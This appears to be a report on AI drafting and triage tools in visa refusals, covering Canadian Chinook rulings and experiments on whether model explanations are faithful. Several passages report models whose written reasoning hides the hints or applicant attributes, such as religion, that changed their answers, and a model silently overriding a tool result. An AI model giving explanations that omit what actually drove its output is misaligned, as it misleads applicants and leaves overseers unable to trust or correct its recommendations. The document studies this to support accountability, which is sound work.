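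The ruling doesn't settle how much a consulate must add when it ticks a box about its own doubts. An applicant refused because a software tool flagged her could rely on the ruling to argue that she should learn the essence of the tool's assessment, since the consulate is also passing on an assessment made elsewhere. The comparison is only partial, however, because the Court was concerned with a second government that had its own officials and courts.

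#### The United States

US law requires much less of consular officers. If an officer finds an applicant inadmissible, section 212(b) of the Immigration and Nationality Act requires a written notice that states the finding and lists the legal provision, but the notice doesn't have to give the facts. The duty doesn't apply to refusals on criminal or security grounds, and the secretary of state can waive it in other cases.

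Many visitors and students fall under a different provision, section 214(b), which presumes that they intend to immigrate until they prove otherwise. A State Department regulation requires officers to tell them the ground of refusal, but an officer only has to cite the section, not mention what caused the doubt, such as a bank deposit. Courts generally won't review the refusal. In *Kerry v. Din* (2015), which concerned an Afghan man's visa, the two Supreme Court justices whose votes decided the case found it enough that the government had cited the law's terrorism provisions.

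An officer who only has to cite a section number has little legal need for a drafting tool, and every sentence the tool adds could be wrong. By contrast, officers at USCIS, which decides applications within the United States, must explain in writing the specific reasons for a denial, so a tool has more to draft and a reviewer has more to check.

### The Chinook cases

Canada's rulings on Chinook are the closest thing to a body of case law on software and visa reasons. Chinook is a display tool, based on Microsoft Excel, that draws on the department's main case system and uses no AI, according to IRCC's *Processing aids*.

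Chinook also offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the applicant, as the judge explained in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024). Choosing one of these is quicker than writing an individual note. The lawyer's website Meurrens on Immigration quotes a message that appears when officers open the program: "If the notes do not reflect your refusal reasons, please write an individual note."

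#### Haghshenas and Raja

In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an officer in Ankara had refused a work permit to an Iranian who wanted to start a lift and escalator business. His business plan projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and it left out the cost of a warehouse. Haghshenas argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had produced the decision, and that no such decision could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

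The judge dismissed the case, holding that an officer had made the decision and that the question was whether it was reasonable, regardless of what software had helped. A different rule, the judge wrote, "would elevate process over substance". The judge accepted that AI had assembled the officer's input, which contradicts IRCC's description of Chinook. The ruling therefore doesn't depend on Chinook being a simple spreadsheet, and a department could cite it to defend using a language model. But Haghshenas hadn't shown that the input was wrong or incomplete, so the case doesn't settle what happens when it is.

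*Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), a Federal Court case, concerned a restaurant owner from Iran who wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in Georgina, Ontario. The officer doubted his sales estimates and couldn't tell how much of the company he owned. Raja argued that Chinook let officers pull information and generate notes on many applications at once, leaving too little time for each. The judge found no evidence that this had affected his case. An applicant with such evidence could still use it, but the judge didn't explain how to get it.

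The officer had also written that Raja was not a director of the company, though its documents listed him as one. The judge considered this mistake minor because the documents still didn't show Raja's share of the business, and the refusal didn't depend on that point alone. So a false statement isn't always enough to overturn a refusal, and if a language model invents one, the applicant still has to show that it mattered to the decision.

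Raja also complained that he had received the officer's notes only after asking for them. The judge saw nothing unfair in this, but IRCC has since begun sending the notes with most refusals.

#### Safarian, Khosravi and the problem with boilerplate

Boilerplate is standard wording that officers reuse from one decision to the next. The judge in Safarian's case recognised much of the officer's text as wording that the court saw repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. Safarian, a 32-year-old industrial engineer, wanted to study for an MBA in Canada, and his employer had promised him a higher position afterwards. The officer objected that his earlier degree was in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years and that the employer's letter didn't mention a pay rise. The notes also described him as "single, mobile, not well established".

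The Federal Court called the main reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after a different degree and some years of work. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested a better reason. The duties in Safarian's CV matched those in the employer's letter almost word for word, so perhaps his job would stay the same. The judge refused to consider this because the officer hadn't written it. A department therefore can't defend a weak refusal by finding, or generating, a better explanation later.

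The judge brought up the Chinook software himself, and the judgment mentions no argument about it from Safarian. The judge held that boilerplate is acceptable if the court can see that the officer thought about the facts. The same boilerplate sentence can be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another.

Five days later, the same judge decided *Khosravi v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) in the Federal Court. Khosravi had an MBA and had worked as an engineer in the oil and gas industry before becoming a tour guide. She wanted to take a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management so she could build a resort on her family's land in northern Iran. The officer used three stock sentences: the course was at a lower level than her earlier studies, it appeared redundant, and it cost too much.

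Each sentence in the refusal could be a good reason in another case, but none addressed the applicant's change of career. The Federal Court held that the officer needed to explain, "perhaps in one sentence", why the course was redundant. The officer seemed to have picked a few facts and produced the reasons by "ticking boxes". The judge didn't know whether the Chinook tool had caused this, but warned that a refusal may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

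Standard wording has legitimate uses. If 200 applicants all fail to send a bank statement, the officer does not need to word each refusal differently. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes another unsuccessful challenge to Chinook, in which the judge saw no problem with members of one family receiving similar reasons, because they had sent the same documents.

A refusal may be inadequate if its wording doesn't address the applicant's evidence. In a later study permit case, brought by a man named Shaikh, the officer wrote that the purpose of the visit was "not consistent with a temporary stay". The Federal Court found that this showed no engagement with Shaikh's reasons for wanting to study in Canada. In another case, the court noted that boilerplate may be inadequate if it overlooks significant evidence that supports the opposite conclusion.

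#### Mehrara and the deleted files

Fatemah Mehrara, who was educated as a chemical engineer, had run a production business in Iran until the pandemic stopped it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's in global management, and she explained in detail how the course would help her build a new business. The officer wrote that it was unclear why someone who was self-employed would choose to study. The officer also thought that bringing her son would weaken her ties to Iran, although her husband was staying there. The judge found that the officer hadn't explained either conclusion and sent the case back.

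Her lawyers had also made a detailed case against Chinook. It included a 1,105-page affidavit, mostly exhibits, from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies such tools. They argued that Chinook had limited the officer's freedom to decide, and they wanted the court to stop presuming that officers who use it have considered all the evidence. They also argued that the record was incomplete because the department hadn't kept the material the officer saw in Chinook.

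The Federal Court rejected all three arguments. The judge called the first speculative. He kept the presumption but added that it should not be hard to rebut when an officer's reasons fail to address important evidence. The department has to include in the record what is relevant to the challenge. Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons didn't match her evidence, and the judge could see that without Chinook's files.

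He also considered what those files contained. The officer's working notes were temporary reminders, and the final notes replaced them. Risk indicators warn officers about patterns of misuse and can come from the fraud-pattern tool ITAT. They might raise concerns about bias in another case, but Mehrara's file had none. Everything else in the spreadsheet was also in the main case system.

Even so, the judge criticised the department's daily deletion of everything its processing tools generate, which he wrote "may not reflect best practice" and might leave the record incomplete in another case, particularly one with risk indicators. He added that requiring officials to justify their use of power would mean little if nobody could find out how they had used it. An earlier case, *Ocran* (2022), had left the issue of the deleted spreadsheets undecided, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada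 jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making*.

This criticism doesn't oblige IRCC to keep anything, because it isn't an order. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes what the ruling entitles applicants to know about the technology as "not much at all". An applicant has to connect the tool to a mistake, but IRCC deletes the best evidence of that connection every day.

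The judge described a partial way round this. An applicant can ask for the missing material under Rule 17 of the court's immigration rules. If the department no longer has it, the court can take the gap into account when assessing whether the decision is justified and transparent. Mehrara's lawyers had not asked because they thought it was pointless. An applicant who suspects a faulty summary should still make the request, and should make the tool part of the challenge from the start, because what is challenged determines which documents count as relevant.

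The outcomes of the five cases depended on the quality of the officers' reasons. Haghshenas and Raja lost after officers had written specific comments on their business plans. Safarian, Khosravi and Mehrara won because the officers hadn't properly addressed their study plans. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) similarly concludes that a general objection to the software fails and that applicants must identify a concrete error. For most applicants, then, the best argument against a refusal is that the written reasons are flawed, and they can make it without knowing anything about the software.

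### Applying the cases to language models

An officer who reads a language model's summary still has to answer the applicant's main points. The Chinook cases aren't rulings on generative AI, but the duty they apply falls on the officer, whatever tool the officer uses.

A court could rule differently on what belongs in the record if the officer used a language model, however. In Mehrara's case, the Federal Court stressed that Chinook, at least in its current version, doesn't rework or characterise the evidence. A summary tool does, and its text isn't copied from anywhere else in the case system. If an officer refused the engineer after reading a summary that left out the sale of her flat, the summary would explain the mistake, and she would have a strong argument that it belongs in the record.

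The department could reply that a summary is a temporary aid, like a working note, but the comparison is weak because a working note contains the officer's own thoughts, while a summary is information the officer received from elsewhere. A court might still side with the department if the reasons and the original documents were enough to decide the case, as they were for Mehrara.

Language models also make it harder to spot an officer who hasn't thought about the case. Stock sentences were a useful clue for the judges in Safarian's and Khosravi's cases, but a drafting tool can easily put the applicant's course, employer and home town into every paragraph. It could have written that Khosravi's diploma seemed redundant "despite your plan to build a resort on your family's land", which mentions her plan without answering it. Details from the file therefore no longer show that anyone considered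 the applicant's argument, so judges and auditors should look for a response to it.

#### Rulings in 2026

Canadian courts don't yet seem to have ruled on an officer's use of generative AI to write reasons. A July survey of recent cases (Karas 2026, in *AI and accountability*) covers Chinook and a lawyer who cited authorities invented by an AI research tool, but no case about AI-written reasons. Kémy Adé's refusal might have led to one, but Powell reported that IRCC reopened her file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider.

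The closest ruling is *Horvath v. Canada*, the "phantom" citation case of 3 November. A division of Canada's refugee tribunal had to decide whether criminal harassment was a serious enough crime for a man to lose his refugee status. It quoted a Federal Court judgment that appeared to settle the point but does not exist. According to Mach, the judge wrote that he could have overlooked a forgotten citation or an accurate paraphrase, but not an invented quotation on the pivotal question.

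Nobody mentioned AI in the case. The man's lawyer suspects carelessness, and the tribunal forbids its members to use AI to write decisions. The ruling still helps show which invented content will matter in court. The false statement about Raja's directorship made no difference because the refusal had other support. The false quotation in Horvath's case concerned the question on which everything else depended. By that measure, Adé's invented job duties would have been serious, because they were the ground for refusing her.

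### One study permit refusal, written two ways

Suppose a pharmacist in Accra applies for a two-year diploma in supply chain management in Ontario. She has worked at the same hospital for eight years, and it has promised her the job of running its new medicines warehouse when she returns. Her first year will cost about C$43,000, including living expenses and travel. Her account holds C$46,000, but C$35,000 of it arrived nine days before she applied, and she hasn't explained where it came from.

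Canadian regulations require students to have enough money available without working in Canada. The officer decides to refuse because of the deposit. The table shows two ways to write that decision.

| Line | Boilerplate | Adequate reasons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The purpose of your visit is not consistent with a temporary stay." | "You plan to run your employer's new medicines warehouse, and I accept that this diploma is relevant to that job." | Answers her main argument and accepts it |
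| 2 | "Your proposed studies are at a lower level than your previous studies." | "The diploma is below your pharmacy degree, but your change of role explains that." | Explains whether the fact matters |
| 3 | "You are single and mobile and have no dependants." | Nothing | Drops a fact that played no part in the decision |
| 4 | "You have not shown that you have sufficient funds." | "Your first year will cost about C$43,000. Your account holds C$46,000, but C$35,000 of that arrived nine days before you applied." | Gives figures that she can check |
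| 5 | Nothing | "You did not explain this deposit or send a document showing where it came from." | Identifies the missing evidence |
| 6 | "Weighing the factors, I am not satisfied that you will leave Canada at the end of your stay." | "I am therefore not satisfied that you have enough money available for your first year without working in Canada, and I refuse the application." | Applies the right legal requirement to lines 4 and 5 |

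The factual statements in the second and third lines of the boilerplate version are all true, so checking them against the file would find no errors. The last line is the worst, because it gives the wrong requirement as the ground for refusal. The applicant might respond by sending more evidence of her ties to Ghana, even though the officer never doubted those ties.

The adequate version is under 100 words, only about 35 more than the boilerplate. The officer could probably leave out the first two lines and still meet the legal standard, since the refusal doesn't depend on the applicant's study plan. They are worth including because they tell her she doesn't need to rewrite the plan.

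Small changes in wording can also change the officer's legal duties. In line 5, the officer notes that evidence is missing. If a drafting tool rewrote this as "the deposit appears intended to inflate your balance", the officer would be accusing the applicant of dishonesty. Canadian officers generally don't have to let applicants respond before a refusal, but they may have to when the concern is about credibility or whether information is genuine, as the Federal Court noted in Haghshenas's case. The new wording could therefore make the process unfair even though the facts hadn't changed. Officers should check drafts for accusations as well as errors.

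The adequate version is lawful only if the officer actually refused because of the deposit. A drafting tool with access to the bank statement could write the same lines for an officer who had refused because the applicant was single, and a judge reading the letter could not tell the difference.

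## Whether a model's explanation can count as reasons

The pharmacist's refusal letter raises two questions, whether an unexplained deposit of C$35,000 justifies a refusal and whether the deposit caused this one. A judge can answer the first by comparing the letter with the file and the law. To answer the second, the judge needs evidence from outside the letter, such as the officer's notes or a log of what was on the officer's screen.

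A letter about the deposit can justify the refusal even if the officer really refused her because she was single. An officer can also honestly report a reason that could not legally justify the refusal, such as a hunch about people from her city.

The same questions arise when a language model recommends a refusal and writes a paragraph explaining it. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and the paragraph can justify the recommendation without doing so.

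### What each kind of explanation can show

Suppose a triage tool gives the pharmacist's application three points for a large unexplained deposit, two for her limited travel history and two for her nationality. It flags every application with five points or more, and hers has seven.

A list of those points is an example of **feature scores**, which show how much each factor contributed to an output. The scores are exact for a tool this simple because they are the calculation itself. For a language model, software can only estimate them, and different methods can give different scores for the same file.

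A **counterfactual** describes a change to the file that would change the result. If she explained the deposit, her total would fall to four and the flag would disappear. Anyone with access to the tool can check this by running it again. If she had a nationality that earned no points, her total would be five and the flag would stay. So a counterfactual can show her what to fix, but it can leave out a factor that counted against her without deciding the result.

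**Written reasoning** is text in which a model sets out steps towards its answer. Newer systems called reasoning models write a long passage of it, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A reader can check whether the reasoning is sound, but only an experiment can show whether the answer depended on it.

Citations to the applicant's file let a reader check a statement against the evidence, but they don't show that the cited passage affected the recommendation. A model whose recommendation depends on nationality can still cite the applicant's bank statement accurately.

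EU law already favours explanations of automated decisions that work like counterfactuals. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). The Court held that the explanation must let the customer understand and challenge the decision, according to IDPC's *European Court rules that a data subject is entitled to an explanation* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Court as rejecting both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The customer must also be able to assess how changes in the data would affect the result, according to Denuit's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision*.

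### Experiments on faithfulness

In the standard experiment, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. They planted cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

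In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a similar study on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not a good reason for an officer to trust an explanation more.

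Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the hinted runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. How a model was built and trained predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did.

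When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases. An officer who types "I'm thinking of refusing this one" gives a drafting tool this kind of hint. The exact percentage is uncertain. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for this kind of hint some of them agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

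A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but a simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. Either way, a department that saves only the final answer discards the more informative text.

#### Hiring, loans and admissions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested decisions that are closer to a visa officer's work than multiple-choice questions are. Seven models screened job, loan and university applicants, using pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. The study looked for attributes that changed the decisions but that the models cited in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

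In the loan test, a sentence about the applicant's religion affected the decisions of Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it gave the debt-to-income ratio as its reason for rejecting one, but approved the other on the grounds that creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

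Other hidden factors included English proficiency and the formality of the writing, both of which vary widely among visa applicants. Several models also favoured women and people with names associated with Black Americans when choosing whom to interview, so a department can't assume it knows which groups a model will favour.

#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

An explanation that leaves out one factor may still be accurate about the others. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer.

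In tests of three small models, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful in every setting when judged by whether it mentioned the hint. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it left out the hint.

They also generated many explanations for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was almost 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

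A figure near 90% could arise even if most explanations omitted the hint. If each explanation has a one-in-eight chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is 1 − (7/8)<sup>16</sup>, or about 88%. An applicant gets only one letter, and if the factor missing from it is her nationality, it hardly helps her that the letter is merely incomplete. The finding is more useful to auditors, who can generate many explanations for one file and look for a factor that most of them omit.

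Newer models won't necessarily give better explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models were significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also notes that OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

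#### Reading a model's internal activity

Some researchers try to avoid relying on what a model writes by studying its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn activations into English and another to turn the English back into activations. Training rewarded the pair for recovering the original activations.

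In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A translation of its activations into English suggested that it had already calculated 491 and relied on that instead of the tool's result, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. A tool that summarizes visa files could fail similarly, by reporting what such files usually contain instead of what the applicant's document says.

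The method also produces false statements. It is more reliable on broad themes than on details, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises checking its findings by other means. In one exercise, auditors looked for a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method and in under 3% without it, so most attempts failed even with the method.

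Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training checks only whether the English contains enough information to recover the numbers. A file number similarly lets a clerk find the pharmacist's application without describing her. They warn that regulators may treat such text as testimony, or its lack of a warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

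They prefer tests that change something inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. In an earlier experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran some tests like this. In one that involved changing a rhyme, the change worked about half the time.

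A related tool, the activation oracle, answers questions about another model's activations. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), it answers in plain sentences that don't indicate how certain they are. A court would expect a human expert to say how sure they were. These methods also need access to a model's internal numbers, which a department that rents a model from a supplier usually doesn't have. For now, they can suggest what to investigate, but they can't show a judge why a model recommended a particular refusal.

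### Can model text serve as an officer's reasons?

The law requires a department to explain why it refused an application. The experiments support the argument that a model's explanation can't meet this requirement, because it may leave out what produced the model's output, and a reader can't tell from the text whether it has.

The usual reply is that people also misreport why they did things. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair on the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Courts still accept officers' reasons because, under standards such as *Vavilov*, judges test whether the reasons justify the decision and don't have to reconstruct the officer's thoughts.

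This reply is right in an ordinary challenge. Suppose a model drafts a paragraph about the pharmacist's deposit, and the officer reads the bank statement, agrees that the deposit matters and refuses her application for that reason. The paragraph now states the officer's reasons, whatever happened inside the model, and the pharmacist can challenge them as she could any other reasons for a refusal.

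But the reply assumes that an officer formed a view. If the officer signed the draft without considering the evidence, the officer had no reasoning for the paragraph to describe, even poorly.

### Claims that depend on the cause

Some challenges can succeed even when the stated reasons are good. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary wanted the census to ask about citizenship and said this would help enforce voting rights law. The US Supreme Court held that the evidence could support the decision but that the stated reason was contrived. The secretary had wanted the question well before the Justice Department asked for it. The Court stressed that judges rarely look behind an official's stated reason and need strong evidence to do so.

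British equality law generally prohibits treating someone worse because of their nationality, with exceptions such as a minister's authorisation. In *Nagarajan v London Regional Transport* (1999), the House of Lords held that discrimination can be unconscious, and that race need only have had a significant influence on the outcome. So even if the pharmacist's deposit was a good reason to refuse her, the refusal could still be unlawful if the officer would have overlooked the same deposit from a French applicant. Her letter wouldn't show whether the officer would have done so.

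An officer must not consider factors the law treats as irrelevant, such as the applicant's informal writing style. Style may have affected the decision even if the decision letter doesn't mention it. In England, the court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very likely have been much the same without the mistake, so both sides may need evidence about what difference the factor made.

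Officials with discretion must not fetter it by following a policy so rigidly that they stop considering exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords allowed a minister to have a policy on grants, provided the ministry listened to anyone with something new to say. An officer who refuses every flagged application has turned the flag into a fixed rule, even if a drafting tool supplies a different, sensible explanation each time.

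A similar problem arose in *Commission v Spain* (C-503/03), which a judge at the EU's Court of Justice discussed in a speech on automated decisions (Biltgen, 2024). Spain had refused visas to men married to EU citizens solely because a shared database contained unexplained alerts about them. In 2006, the Court ruled that Spain should first have checked whether the men were a genuine threat. EU law gave the men stronger rights than most visa applicants have, but an officer who relies on an unexplained flag makes the same mistake.

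In *Baker v. Canada* (1999), a Jamaican woman who had Canadian-born children asked to stay in Canada on humanitarian grounds. A junior immigration officer wrote hostile notes about her mental illness and the number of children she had, and a senior officer used the notes to refuse her. The Supreme Court of Canada treated the notes as the reasons for the decision and found that a reasonable person would see bias in them. It also held that the duty to be impartial applies to every officer who plays a significant part in a decision, not just the one who makes it.

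A court might not extend that duty to a language model, since it isn't an officer. But a slanted summary could affect a senior officer much as those notes did. The Canadian test for bias depends on how the matter would look to a reasonable, informed person, so an applicant might succeed by showing the court the summary, without proving what the officer thought. This would be much harder for an applicant who had only a polished letter.

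An officer can give sworn evidence about what they considered, which a court can compare with notes and emails from the time. If a department asks a model six months later why it recommended a refusal, the model produces new text, not a memory of the first run.

### The EU's passenger-data ruling

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the EU's Court of Justice considered what happens when nobody can explain why software flagged someone. A Belgian human rights association had challenged Belgium's version of an EU directive under which airlines send governments data about their passengers. Software compares the data with watchlists and pre-determined criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals.

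The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive in June 2022 but restricted its use, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Authorities can't use self-learning AI that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Officials must check every match themselves, partly because the software had produced a fairly substantial number of false matches.

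The Court connected the ban to the right to an effective remedy. It said, as quoted in *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, that opaque AI might make it "impossible to understand the reason why a given program arrived at a ...". A passenger must understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the programs work. So must the passenger, except where state security is at risk.

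The ruling interprets a directive that expressly requires "pre-determined" criteria, and it prohibits systems that can change themselves. It doesn't ban language models from visa offices, since a language model usually stays the same until someone installs a new version. In its AI strategy, IRCC also calls self-adapting systems generally unsuitable for administrative decisions because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce. A department can make a fixed model's output easier to reproduce by saving the version and settings, but that doesn't explain the output.

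The Court's reasoning about remedies applies more widely than its ban. The Court relied partly on *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, its earlier ruling that authorities must tell visa applicants the specific ground for a refusal. If a model's recommendation substantially determined a Schengen refusal, the applicant could argue that the judge needs to know how the model arrived at that recommendation. An explanation written by the same model would not be enough, because the experiments show that such explanations can omit the deciding factor. The department would also need test results, or evidence that the officer decided independently.

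### Deciding before or after reading the draft

A department's strongest evidence of independence is that the officer decided before the model wrote anything. Suppose the officer reads the pharmacist's file and records, "Refuse: C$35,000 deposit nine days before application, source not explained." A drafting tool then turns the note into a letter. The note shows the officer's reason, and a reviewer can compare it with the letter. Whether the model's explanations are faithful hardly matters here, because the model didn't recommend anything. The main danger is that the letter adds a ground that wasn't in the note, such as doubts about her study plan.

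This changes if the officer opens a finished draft refusal before forming a view. The draft may then be one cause of the decision. It recommends a result, even if the department describes the tool as a writing aid, and it directs the officer's attention to the evidence that supports that result. What led the model to draft a refusal therefore matters, because the officer may have adopted a hidden factor along with the wording.

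Adopting someone else's text isn't automatically unlawful. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a judgment in which the trial judge had copied 321 of 368 paragraphs almost word for word from one side's written arguments. The Court held that copying alone didn't show that the judge had failed to think about the case. A department could rely on this ruling to defend an officer who adopted a model's draft.

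However, that judge had sat through a trial, and both sides had been able to answer the arguments that the judge copied. A visa applicant doesn't see the model's draft before the refusal. An officer who adopts the draft needs some other evidence of independent thought, such as notes on the main documents or changes to the draft's substance, because correcting its grammar proves very little.

#### Reasons written later

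Courts are wary of reasons given only after a decision is challenged. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), an English council refused to house a family because it wasn't satisfied that relatives had harassed them abroad. After the family went to court, a council officer said that he had accepted the harassment and refused them for a different reason. The Court of Appeal wouldn't let the council replace its reasons. Later evidence can clarify the basis for a decision but should not normally change it. The judge in Safarian's case took a similar approach when the government's lawyer suggested a better reason at the hearing.

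Given the file and the legal test, a language model can write a convincing defence of almost any refusal in seconds, even after the decision has been made. A department should therefore save timestamped copies of the officer's note and every draft, and label anything it generates after the decision as a later explanation. If the only good explanation for a refusal was written after the applicant challenged it, the department should reconsider the application instead of sending the new explanation to the court.

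### Changing one fact

A reviewer who suspects that a draft's stated reasons are not its real basis can change one fact in the file and run the tool again. The result and the stated reasons should either both change or both stay the same. The reviewer otherwise needs to use the same documents, instructions and model version as the officer.

The first change is to the stated reason. The pharmacist's draft refusal cites an unexplained deposit, so the reviewer adds a contract showing that she sold some land for C$35,000. If the tool still recommends refusal, the unexplained deposit wasn't essential to the recommendation.

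The other change is to a fact that should make no difference, such as nationality. The reviewer might turn the applicant into a Kenyan pharmacist who lives and works in Accra, with everything else the same. (In an asylum claim, nationality is often central, so this comparison would make no sense.)

| Change | Recommendation | Stated reasons | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit explained | Changes to approval | No longer object to the deposit | The recommendation depended on the deposit, as the draft claimed |
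| Deposit explained | Stays at refusal | Give a new ground | The original draft may have left out what mattered |
| Nationality | Changes to approval | Don't mention nationality | Nationality affected the result, and the draft hid this |
| Nationality | Changes to approval | Mention nationality | The draft reported the factor, and the department must show that using it is lawful |
| Nationality | Stays at refusal | Become more or less suspicious of the same deposit | Nationality affected how the tool described the evidence |
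| Nationality | Stays at refusal | Stay the same | The test found no effect in this file |

The reviewer needs to run each version more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same file. If a tool recommends refusal 70% of the time whatever the nationality, single runs of the two versions will disagree 42% of the time by chance. Suppose the reviewer runs each version 20 times, and the tool recommends refusal 14 times for the Ghanaian and 6 times for the Kenyan. If nationality made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur in about one in 40 tests.

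The edited file also has to remain believable. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to filter out pairs that differed in more than the intended attribute, but their software still produced some odd combinations. If the passport lists Kenya and the application form still lists Ghana, the tool's output may change because of the contradiction rather than the nationality. The reviewer should change every mention of the nationality, then have someone else compare the two files.

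For a summary tool, the reviewer compares what each summary includes. If the tool mentions the land sale for the Kenyan applicant but omits it for the Ghanaian, it could lead an officer to decide the two cases differently, even though it recommends nothing.

A tool may have relied on a characteristic even if removing it doesn't change the result. In the points example, the pharmacist's nationality contributed two of her seven points, but she was still flagged without them. Under *Nagarajan*, that contribution might still be a significant influence. Small effects are also easy to miss. On balance, the religious preference in the loan test changed the outcome for about one application in 27, so checking a single file would usually not have revealed it. Only tests across many cases can reliably find an effect of that size.

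The test shows how the tool behaves but doesn't show what the officer was thinking. A reviewer can't ask the same officer to decide the case again as if for the first time. But if the draft fails the test and the officer read it before deciding, the department has good reason to distrust the refusal. A different officer should then decide the application from the original documents, without seeing the draft.

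## Making the officer's review real

Having a second officer decide a case from scratch is too expensive for most files, so departments usually rely on the first officer to notice when a summary, flag or draft is wrong. The rules on automated decisions also give a lot of weight to that officer's involvement. How well this review protects applicants depends on how often officers catch the tool's mistakes.

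### How a tool can mislead an officer

Automation bias can lead an officer to miss something because the tool didn't mention it, or to accept something the tool got wrong. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), an experiment in which people did a monitoring task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

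Either mistake could harm the asylum claimant whose brother told her that the police had come to her house. If the summary omits her earlier report to the police, the officer may never ask why they didn't help her. If it wrongly states that the police confronted her at home, the officer may believe it without checking the transcript, even though opening it takes one click.

Anchoring differs from automation bias because it can affect even an officer who rejects the machine's answer. Suppose an officer would have put an applicant's risk of overstaying at 20%, but sees a score of 80%, thinks it far too high, and settles on 40%. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers measure this pull as the "weight of advice", the distance the person moved divided by the distance from their first estimate to the advice. Here it is 20/60, or a third.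 *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, also counts the two effects separately, treating new errors that appear after AI advice as automation bias and a general shift towards the AI's figures as anchoring.

Anchoring can also happen without a computer. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites experiments in which professional judges showed it, and a colleague's hostile note could have the same effect on a visa officer as a risk score.

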